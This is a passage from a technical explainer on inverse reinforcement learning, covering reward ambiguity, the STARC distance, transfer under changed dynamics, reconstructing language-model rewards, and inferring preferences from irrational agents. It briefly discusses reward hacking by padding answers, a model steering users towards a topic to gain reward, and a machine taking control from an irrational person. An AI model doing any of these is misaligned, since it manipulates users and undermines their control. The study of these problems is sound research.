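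That disagreement matters if a learning algorithm misses the best policy, which Skalse and colleagues note often happens in practice. In the two rooms, the person who likes A almost as much as B and the person who likes leaving B have the same best policy, worth 9 to each of them from A. If the algorithm misses that policy, the better alternative depends on whose reward it was given. Staying in A forever is worth 8 to the first person and 0 to the second, while shuttling between the rooms is worth 0 to the first and about 7.1 to the second.

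Treating the recovered reward as a description of what the person wants can lead to mistakes even in the original environment. If someone recovered the shaped reward with potential 5 in A and took it literally, they might keep moving the person out of B to please them. But the person gets nothing from leaving if the true reward is the original one.

### Planning with a lower discount factor

Suppose the observer recovers this shaped reward from a person with a discount factor of 0.9, then uses it to plan with a factor of 0.5. The table gives the value of taking each action once and acting optimally afterwards.

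| Action | Value under the true reward | Value under the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.5 | −1 |
| Leave A | 1 | −3 |
| Stay in B | 2 | 3 |
| Leave B | 0.5 | 4 |

Under the true reward, the best plan is still to go to B and stay. Under the shaped reward, the best plan is to leave B and stay in A, which gives values of 4 in B and −1 in A. Under the true reward, this second plan earns 0 from either room, the least any policy can earn.

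With a potential of 200 and a new discount factor of 0.89, the shaping acts like an extra reward of 2 for each step that ends in A. This is twice the reward for staying in B, so the best plan under the recovered reward is wrong. With a potential of 5, the best plan stays correct as long as the new discount factor is above 0.75. The observer cannot tell from behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9 which potential the recovered reward contains.

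Skalse and Abate illustrate the same problem with a journey that an agent can make directly or through a middle state. Adding $\gamma_1X$ to the reward for the first leg of the detour and subtracting $X$ from the reward for the second leaves the detour's value unchanged at discount factor $\gamma_1$. At $\gamma_2$, the same adjustment changes the detour's value by $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)X$, so a large enough $X$ can determine which route is better. They prove that for any change of discount factor, some rewards that fit the same behaviour have different optimal policies under the new factor, provided the agent's action affects the next state somewhere in the environment.

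### Changing the transition probabilities

New transition probabilities can make a recovered reward even less reliable when rewards depend on the next state. The probabilities often change when a robot trained in simulation moves to the real world, where the physics differ slightly. Skalse and colleagues change only the probabilities and keep the states, actions and discount factor fixed. They prove that, for any choice of one number per action in each state, some reward fits all the old behaviour and has exactly those numbers as its average rewards in the new environment, for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed.

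The construction uses redistribution over next states. Suppose the door out of A jams in 20 per cent of attempts while the observer watches, and in 30 per cent later. Trying the door is worth 0 on average in the first environment under each of these rewards:

| Reward if the door opens | Reward if it jams | Average at 20% jams | Average at 30% jams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −20 | 80 | 0 | 10 |
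| 20 | −80 | 0 | −10 |

With the other rewards unchanged, the three possible people behave identically at first. After the change, the first still goes to B and stays there, the second keeps returning to A to try the door again, and the third never leaves A.

Skalse and Abate give an example in which the two environments lead to opposite behaviour. An agent moves on a grid that wraps around at the edges. In the slippery version, an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. In the dry version, the agent always moves in the direction it intends.

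Two example rewards produce the reversal. The first gives 1 for any step to the right, diagonal or not, and −1 for any step to the left. The second gives −1 for a step straight right, 2 for a diagonal step right, 1 for a step straight left and −2 for a diagonal step left. Both give 0 for a step straight up or down. On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under either reward, since the second averages $(-1+2+2)/3=1$. On the dry grid, an agent with the first reward goes right and an agent with the second goes left.

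### How far apart two rewards are

To measure how bad a wrong reward is, we need a distance that ignores harmless differences. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work, because doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing any choices. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for standardised reward comparison, defines a family of distances that standardise both rewards before comparing them.

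In the version that Skalse and Abate use, the calculation first finds the smallest reward that shaping and redistribution can turn each reward into, where size means the square root of the sum of squares. It divides this reward by its size, which removes the choice of unit, and then takes half the ordinary distance between the two results:

$$d(R_1,R_2)=\frac12\left\|\frac{c(R_1)}{\|c(R_1)\|}-\frac{c(R_2)}{\|c(R_2)\|}\right\|.$$

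Here $c(R)$ is the smallest version of $R$. For the original person in the two rooms, it is the reward the bell-curve prior selected earlier. If $c(R)$ is zero, so that every policy is equally good, it stays zero.

Each standardised reward is an arrow of length 1. A distance of 0 means the arrows coincide and the two rewards rank all policies the same way. A distance of 1 means they point in opposite directions, so the best policy for one reward is the worst for the other. Arrows at right angles have a distance of about 0.71.

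The distance depends on the environment. The next table compares the true reward with the version shaped by a potential of 5 in A, for different planning discount factors.

| Discount factor used for planning | Best plan under the shaped reward | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Go to B and stay | 0 |
| 0.8 | Go to B and stay | 0.20 |
| 0.72 | Stay in whichever room you start in | 0.49 |
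| 0.6 | Go to A and stay | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | Go to A and stay | 0.86 |

At 0.8 the best plan is still right, but the distance is above zero because the shaped reward makes some inferior plans look better than they are.

The distance also limits how much an agent can lose. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total that policy $\pi$ earns on average under the true reward. If the learned reward ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ loses at most

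$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\bigl(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\bigr)\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form for the worst such switch, with a smaller constant in place of $U$. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. The constants depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.2 can correspond to different losses in different environments.

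They tested the family on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The distance correlated at 0.86 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD, which remove shaping but not redistribution. Estimating the distance from samples is harder. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 on a scale that ran to 2 instead of 1, although the true distance was 0. The estimates still put the test rewards in the expected order.

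Skalse and Abate use the distance to strengthen their transfer results. They consider all the rewards that fit any given behaviour of a perfect or maximum-entropy agent. After any change in the transition probabilities, even in a single state, the greatest distance between two of these rewards is 1. The same holds after any change in the discount factor, under the condition mentioned above. In the two rooms, potentials of a million and minus a million in A fit the same behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.5, one acts as a very large reward for entering A and the other as a very large penalty, so the distance between them is almost exactly 1.

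### When a small change is safe

These theorems describe the worst reward that fits, which is often extreme. If the share of jams rises from 20 to 21 per cent, raising the average reward for trying the door from 0 to 10 requires rewards of −200 when it opens and 800 when it jams. If the observer knows that all rewards lie between −1 and 1, a shift of one percentage point between two outcomes changes the average by at most 0.02. That bound is reassuring as long as the differences in average reward between the person's options are much larger than 0.02.

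The theorem about arbitrary averages also needs rewards that depend on the next state, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. If rewards depend only on states and actions, redistribution is impossible. The observer may still recover a shaped reward whose shaping term averages the next potential over the old probabilities. In the new environment, the part that fails to cancel is

$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\bigl[P_a(s,s')-\tilde P_a(s,s')\bigr]\Phi(s'),$$

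where $P$ holds the old probabilities and $\tilde P$ the new ones. The error shrinks in proportion to the change in the probabilities, but grows in proportion to the potential.

Suppose the observer watches the original person while the doors always work and recovers a reward with potential $X$ in A. Later the door out of A jams in a fraction $q$ of attempts. Trying it repeatedly is still the best plan under the true reward, for any $q$ below 1. Under the recovered reward, it is the best plan only if $q$ is below $10/(10+X)$:

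| Potential in A | Share of jams at which the plan goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 5 | 67% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

A small change is therefore safe for a reward with modest shaping. The behaviour does not show how much shaping there is, so the observer needs some other assurance that it is modest. Skalse and Abate suggest that if the true reward is probably simple or sparse, and the algorithm looks for such rewards, then only those rewards need to be compared. The observer can also watch the person in several environments before relying on the reward in a new one.

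Some changes to the environment are safe because of their structure, as we saw for shaping on transitions when only the doors change. No such argument covers states the agent could never reach before. Skalse and colleagues note that the learned reward for those states mostly reflects the biases built into the learning algorithm.

### Simulated robots under different gravity

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, tested reward transfer on four simulated walking and hopping robots. They learned rewards by adversarial imitation, which trains an imitator against a classifier, as Fu, Luo and Levine's method does. They then trained new policies on each learned reward while gravity varied at random among 20 values between 5.3 and 18 m/s² (Earth's is about 9.8).

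Their method, DARL, compresses the classifier's state and action inputs into codes that carry as little information as possible about the next state, so that the classifier cannot easily build a shaping term from them. It also averages the scores of classifiers saved throughout training, because Luo and colleagues had found that a classifier from the end of training no longer scores unskilled agents accurately. In one test, such a classifier gave poor behaviour a higher reward than good behaviour.

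The evaluation measured how often the learned reward and the true reward agreed on whether a training update had improved the policy. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Robot | DARL | Best of five other versions | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

Policies trained on DARL's reward earned almost as much true reward as policies trained on the true reward itself. They also did at least as well as an imitator's old policy moved unchanged to the new gravity, which matters because a recovered reward is of little use there if copying the old behaviour works better. The state-only version of Fu, Luo and Levine's method scored between 0.29 and 0.61.

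The experiment is evidence that learned rewards can remain useful after a moderate, structured change. It doesn't show that DARL found the true reward, because the score compares only successive policies from one course of training. The other methods may also have failed more because of forgetting than because of ambiguity. The clearest evidence about ambiguity comes from HalfCheetah. When Luo and colleagues switched off the penalty on information about the next state, the robot could still learn to run from the reward under the original gravity but learned nothing from it under changed gravity. Too large a penalty also made results worse, because it removed information that the reward needed. A person may care where an action leads, and a method that withholds this information from the classifier can remove a real preference along with the shaping.

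### Rewards behind a language model's answers

Researchers have begun to apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models. Developers often train these models using a reward model, a program that has learned to score answers from people's comparisons of them. An outsider who has the baseline model and the trained one, but not the reward model, may want to reconstruct the reward from the difference between the first two.

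If we treat a whole answer as one action, there is no next state to plan for. Training in its standard form chooses the probabilities $\pi(y|x)$ of answers $y$ to a prompt $x$ to maximise

$$\sum_y\pi(y|x)R(x,y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}.$$

The second term penalises departures from the baseline $\pi_0$, with weight $\beta$. This is almost the maximum-entropy model, with the baseline in place of an even split and $\beta$ as the temperature. By the same argument as for the softmax rule, $R(x,y)-\beta\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x))$ must be the same for every answer to a given prompt. Since the probabilities add up to 1, it follows that

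$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_0(y|x)e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The two models determine the log-ratio but not $Z(x)$. If we add the same number $b(x)$ to the reward of every answer to a prompt $x$, $Z(x)$ is multiplied by $e^{b(x)/\beta}$ and the trained model stays the same. The models therefore determine the reward only up to an offset for each prompt, and also only up to scale if $\beta$ is unknown.

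Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and training raises the probability of the more careful one from 20 to 65 per cent. With $\beta=1$, the log-ratios are 1.18 and −0.83, so the careful answer's reward is about 2 higher. The rewards might be 2 and 0, or 102 and 100. If the probabilities change in the same way for a second prompt, its rewards might be −98 and −100. We cannot tell from the models before and after training whether the answers to one prompt scored higher than the answers to the other.

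The offset has no effect on retraining with single prompts, even from a different baseline model, because the model doesn't choose its prompts. It does matter to an auditor who wants to rank answers across prompts or flag every answer below some score. It would also matter in a conversation, where an answer influences what the user asks next. If the reconstructed reward had a high offset for questions about football, a model trained on the total reward over a conversation would score higher by steering users towards football.

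### What the reconstructions recovered

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on five known reward models and then tried to reconstruct those rewards from the language models' outputs. For each prompt, a network scored one answer from the trained model and several from the baseline, and it was trained to give the trained model's answer the highest score. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change which answer ranks highest or the probability the network assigns to each answer. The training objective therefore doesn't determine this offset, which depends on the network's design and starting point.

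The reconstructed rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the known ones. The paper's introduction gives a correlation of at least 0.89 in all five cases, but its results list 0.89 for only one. The reconstructed and known rewards agreed on which of two answers was better 84 to 88 per cent of the time.

Beigi and colleagues also retrained the baseline on the reconstructed reward and compared the result with the original trained model:

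| Model | Average score from the known reward model | Wins against the original trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Retrained on the reconstructed reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Original trained model | 4.55 | 50% |

Another language model, GPT-4, judged the wins. By these measures, the reconstruction recovered most of what training had changed. The difference between the models' output probabilities shrank less. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original trained model, a standard measure of that difference, was 0.046 for the baseline and 0.024 after retraining. Retraining also cannot check the offsets, since they don't affect it. Beigi and colleagues say that their method doesn't need the exact reward, only one that explains the change in behaviour.

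They use the reconstructed reward to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores through tricks such as padding its answers. They split the reward into features and flag those that contribute unusually large amounts on known examples of hacking. The resulting hacking score was higher for a hacked answer than for an ordinary one in 86 to 91 per cent of random pairs. The offset could still mislead an auditor who reads the individual features. A feature that responds only to the prompt contributes only to the offset, but it may look suspicious merely because the known examples come from unusual prompts.

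Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, claim to reduce the ambiguity itself. They worked on models trained to avoid toxic language, using pairs of answers from the baseline and the trained model. Their reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, $\theta\cdot h(y)$, and an ordinary comparison requires only that the trained model's answer score at least as high as the baseline's. When the current reward gets a pair wrong or nearly ties it, the method demands a gap of at least $M$:

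$$\theta\cdot\bigl(h(y^+)-h(y^-)\bigr)\ge M>0.$$

Their proof that these extra demands always shrink the feasible set is sound, but the smaller set can contain almost the same preferences. If some weights rank the pair correctly by a gap of 0.01, multiplying them by $100M$ widens the gap to the required margin $M$ without changing the order of any two answers. Unless the size of the weights is limited, the margin therefore eliminates only exact ties and weights that are too small, and keeps every strict ranking that the comparisons allowed. With a limit, it does rule out some rankings, but then, like Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule, it amounts to an assumption that the true reward clearly distinguishes the answers in these pairs.

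Patel and colleagues also conclude that measures of spread, such as the variance or the distance to the true reward, cannot increase when the set of candidate rewards shrinks. This is true of the greatest distance between two candidates, but averages can increase. If the candidate values for some reward are 0, 0.1 and 1 and the true value is 0, eliminating 0.1 raises the average distance to the true value from 0.37 to 0.5.

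Their model has no offsets because the reward doesn't depend on the prompt. That assumption is reasonable for toxicity, which depends mostly on the words of the answer. It would fail for helpfulness, since "yes" can be a good answer to one question and a dangerous one to another.

Patel and colleagues report that their method came closer to the known reward than standard methods did, by the STARC distance and other measures, and that retraining on its rewards reduced toxicity more. These results show that the reward ranks answers better, but they are not evidence about the offsets, which the STARC distance removes along with all other shaping before comparing two rewards. One variant of the method also uses toxicity labels to find the pairs that the reward gets wrong. If the labels resolve any ambiguity, they do so by adding information that the models' behaviour did not contain.

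## When the person's rationality is unknown

All the methods so far assume a known rule for how a reward leads to behaviour. The person either always chooses the best action or chooses randomly, with better actions more likely. But people forget, put things off and misjudge risks, and many of these errors are systematic. An observer who doesn't know how a person errs has to use the same choices to infer both what the person wants and how well they pursue it.

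### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the rule that links reward to behaviour a planner. A planner $p$ maps any reward function to a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward $R$ fit the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

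In the two rooms, the person leaves A and stays in B. Each row of this table explains that policy perfectly:

| Planner | Stay in A | Leave A | Stay in B | Leave B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the plan with the highest total reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows the plan with the lowest total reward | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Leaves A and stays in B whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
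| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The person in the first row likes being in B. The person in the second row hates it and always follows the worst possible plan. Negating every reward also negates every plan's total reward, so the worst plan under $-R$ is the best plan under $R$.

The person in the third row acts from habit and cares about nothing, but the same habit would fit any other reward too. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general version as their first theorem. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the same policy. Behaviour therefore rules out no rewards unless we assume something about the planner, whereas it ruled out some when we assumed perfect choice.

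An assistant who wants to help the person also has no policy that guarantees a small loss. For any reward $R$, the assistant's loss under $R$ plus its loss under $-R$ equals the gap between the best and worst policies under $R$, so one of the two losses is at least half that gap. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a person who starts in A earns 1 for leaving A or staying in B and −1 for staying in A. The best policy is worth 10 and the worst −10, so whatever the assistant does, it loses at least 10 under this reward or its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general bound, half of the greatest possible loss, from work by Everitt and co-authors.

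### Why more environments do not help

Earlier, jamming a door let the observer distinguish people who had behaved identically when the doors worked. This worked because the planner was known and stayed the same. But a perfect maximiser of $R$ and a perfect minimiser of $-R$ make the same choices whatever the doors and discount factor, so no experiment on their behaviour can tell them apart.

A new environment can still rule out a particular pair. Suppose someone rewires room A so that the action "stay" leads to B and the action "leave" does nothing. The person in the first row of the table now chooses "stay", while the person in the fourth row still chooses "leave", which has the higher immediate reward.

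However, the observer can treat the old and new layouts as one large environment whose states record both the layout and the room. The person's behaviour across both layouts is then a single policy, so the theorem still applies and every reward fits with some planner. The short-sighted planner in the fourth row also fits again if the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each layout. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish this problem from Amin and Singh's experimental ambiguity, which new environments can remove.

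### Does simplicity help?

When many explanations fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Describing a habit that covers every situation seems to require a long list, while "likes B and plans well" is short. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether simplicity would pick out the right pair of reward function and planner. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes an object.

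Any pair that fits also describes the policy, because a short extra instruction can apply the planner to the reward. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code can also turn a program for the policy into one of the strange pairs in the table. For instance, the code can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then choose the highest immediate reward. The strange pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair that fits can be. The habit doesn't need a long list, because its program can calculate the best route to B just as a good planner would.

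Similarly, a preference for simplicity gives little reason to choose between a person's reward $R$ and its opposite, $-R$. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ does with $-R$. If $(p,R)$ fits the person's behavior, so does $(-p,-R)$, and describing the second pair takes only two extra minus signs.

Both results assume a reasonable programming language, one that can express these steps briefly. In a contrived language, the single symbol 0 could stand for the right pair, while every other pair could need a long program. Even in an ordinary language, a pair that is almost as simple as another can be much less probable, because a standard simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit of program. If the two minus signs add 10 bits, the version without them is about 1,000 times more probable under the prior. But which version needs the minus signs depends on whether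 the language has a built-in command for maximising or for minimising, and the person's behaviour cannot settle that.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the strange ones. If so, choosing the simplest pair would give the wrong answer. They point out that a reasonable pair has to include details such as the size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and one person's judgement can change with the order of the questions. People have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating people's goals from their mistakes.

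These arguments are suggestive but not conclusive. People's behaviour includes talking about their own mistakes, so a program for the policy might already contain most of the information about their biases, and a short addition might be able to extract it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people's assessments of themselves vary with how a question is worded, so the program must also specify which answers to trust. This shows that someone has to make that choice, but not that specifying it takes a long program. The main result doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the right pair were as simple as the others, simplicity would not distinguish it from them.

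Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Minimising only the reward's complexity favours the person who cares about nothing, and minimising only the planner's complexity favours the short-sighted planners. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the habit, which takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all the extreme cases, but it would still allow a mixture, such as a person who acts from habit in half of all situations and takes the highest immediate reward in the rest.

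### Assumptions about what people want

People constantly judge that others have acted against their own interests, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because the assumptions concern which rewards a person is likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

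If the observer assumes the person likes staying in B more than staying in A, only the first and fourth rows of the table remain. Even then, the observer doesn't know whether the person looks ahead or just enjoys the act of leaving A.

Whether changing someone's behaviour counts as helping them also depends on such assumptions. Suppose a company shows people manipulative adverts and sales rise. The buyers may still be rational and really want the product after seeing the adverts. Or their preferences may be unchanged, and the adverts have made them act against those preferences. Both explanations fit every purchase. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, under the second kind of explanation, a machine that only maximised an irrational person's reward would have a reason to take control away from them.

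### Learning how people err

An observer can also measure a person's biases on tasks where the observer knows the reward. Suppose a perfect planner with an unknown discount factor chooses one coin now over two coins a step later. If the person values only the coins, their discount factor is at most 0.5. The observer can apply this limit to the two rooms. If moving earns 0 and staying in B earns 1, then leaving A shows that staying there earns at most 0.5. A discount factor of 0.9 would have allowed up to 0.9.

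In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues studied whether a program could learn the planner from data instead of having a researcher specify it. According to Skalse and Abate, the program learned the planner and the reward in two separate steps, and the experiments revealed significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann call a related method a promising first try. It starts with a nearly rational planner and then adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent.

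Known rewards help only if the person makes the same kinds of mistakes in the new task. Someone might be impatient with coins but move between rooms from habit, and the observer's data from both tasks would also be consistent with this. Assuming that a bias carries over is often sensible, but it is still an assumption about the planner.

Researchers can also build known biases into the model. Skalse and Abate mention methods for people who avoid or seek risk, and for people who are most impatient when a reward is close. When the bias is known, biased behaviour can be more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards on offer, while an optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger reward.

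Suppose a person can reach for a prize worth 1 or a prize worth 4, and either attempt has an even chance of ending in the hole, which is worth −10. Someone who knows the odds walks away, as they would from any prize worth less than 10, so the observer can't tell which prize they prefer. An optimist who puts the chance of falling at 10 per cent expects 2.6 from the larger prize and −0.1 from the smaller, so they reach for the larger one. An observer who knows about the optimism can infer from this choice which prize is worth more. But an observer who assumes the person judges the risk correctly would infer that the chosen prize is worth more than 10.

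### Which modelling errors are harmless

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much a slightly wrong one distorts the inferred rewards. Suppose the original person is distracted whenever they are in A and tosses a coin to decide whether to leave, but still stays in B 84 per cent of the time. An observer who uses the maximum-entropy model at temperature 1, and knows that moving earns 0, infers rewards of 0.55 for staying in A and 1.14 for staying in B. The true rewards are 0 and 1, so the observer has mistaken distraction for a liking for A.

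Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, work out which errors an observer can tolerate. For an error to be tolerable under the maximum-entropy model, a person with reward $R$ must behave exactly as the model predicts for some other reward $t(R)$. The observer then infers $t(R)$, or a reward that ranks all policies the same way. The error is tolerable if the STARC distance between $R$ and $t(R)$ is small for every possible $R$.

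A wrong temperature causes no error under this test, because it only rescales the inferred reward. The same is true of any other mistake that only adds potential shaping or redistributes reward over next states, since behaviour doesn't determine either one. The perfect-choice model lacks this tolerance when the permitted distance is small, because even when the model is correct, it leaves rewards with different rankings indistinguishable.

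A wrong discount factor is more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed factor differs at all from the person's, the inferred reward may be at least 0.5 away from the true one, on a scale where 1 means the opposite ranking of policies. This holds for both perfect and maximum-entropy agents, as long as actions affect the next state somewhere in the environment. They prove the same for even slightly wrong transition probabilities.

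As with planning at a new discount factor, the damage comes from shaping that cancels out at only one factor, here the one the observer assumed. How bad it gets depends heavily on how the observer chooses among the rewards that fit. In the two rooms, if the observer correctly assumes that moving earns 0, only one reward fits for each assumed factor:

| Assumed discount factor | Stay in A | Stay in B |
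|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 (correct) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | 1.20 |

Even a large error in the discount factor now does little harm, and the best plan is still to go to B. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers the worst reward that fits, because the example is small and its assumption about moving is true. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward. In the work on partial identifiability, they also cite experiments by Chan and co-authors, who found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that better models reduce them.

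Small errors in the observed policy can also lead an observer to the wrong reward. Suppose one person earns 0.01 for staying in B, another earns −0.01, and all other rewards are 0. At temperature 1, the first stays in B 50.4 per cent of the time and the second 49.6 per cent. They behave almost identically, but their rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward has this problem. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve it, because a large reward can be almost entirely shaping, with only a tiny part that affects behaviour. An observer could instead assume that the person cares noticeably about at least one choice, which would exclude both people in this example.

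### When a belief looks like a preference

A person plans with the transition probabilities they believe in, which may be wrong. Suppose the original person thinks the door out of A jams in 80 per cent of attempts, when in fact it always works, and never updates this belief. At temperature 1, they leave A 58 per cent of the time and stay in B 94 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that the person knows how the doors work, and that moving earns 0, can explain these choices exactly with rewards of 0.71 for staying in A and 1.64 for staying in B. But the person gets no reward for staying in A and only thinks that it is hard to get out.

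In the two rooms, Rawat and Rust count nine unknowns if the observer knows neither the person's beliefs nor their discount factor: four rewards, one probability for each of the four actions, and the discount factor. The choice frequencies give only two numbers. Economists usually remove the beliefs from the unknowns by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Methods that learn from recorded transitions without estimating the probabilities make the same assumption implicitly, because they use what happened in place of what the person expected.

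If the observer knows the reward instead, choices can reveal beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and co-authors (2025). A server chooses where to aim each serve, and the researchers assume a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they can infer from the choices how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. A perfect planner who aims wide at a given score must believe that aiming wide gives at least as good a chance of winning as the alternatives. If the match records show that another direction works better, the researchers can attribute the choice to a false belief. Anderson and co-authors argue that distorted beliefs explain the servers' suboptimal play.

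Tennis suits this method because winning is a very plausible goal. But a server might also want to save energy for the next game, and part of that preference would then appear in the model's estimates as a false belief. Or the server might have correct beliefs but fail to work out the best plan from them. Rawat and Rust say there is still little work on distinguishing poor planning from irrational beliefs.

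Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which two rewards, exact opposites in that situation, lead to the same action when paired with different beliefs. Alice has a full house, and Bob, who has been betting very confidently, can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand.

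If Alice were a computer program, we could look at her code. If the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she seems to want money. If it estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls when that chance is below one half, she seems to want Bob to win. Even then, we would need to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and human brains have no such labels.
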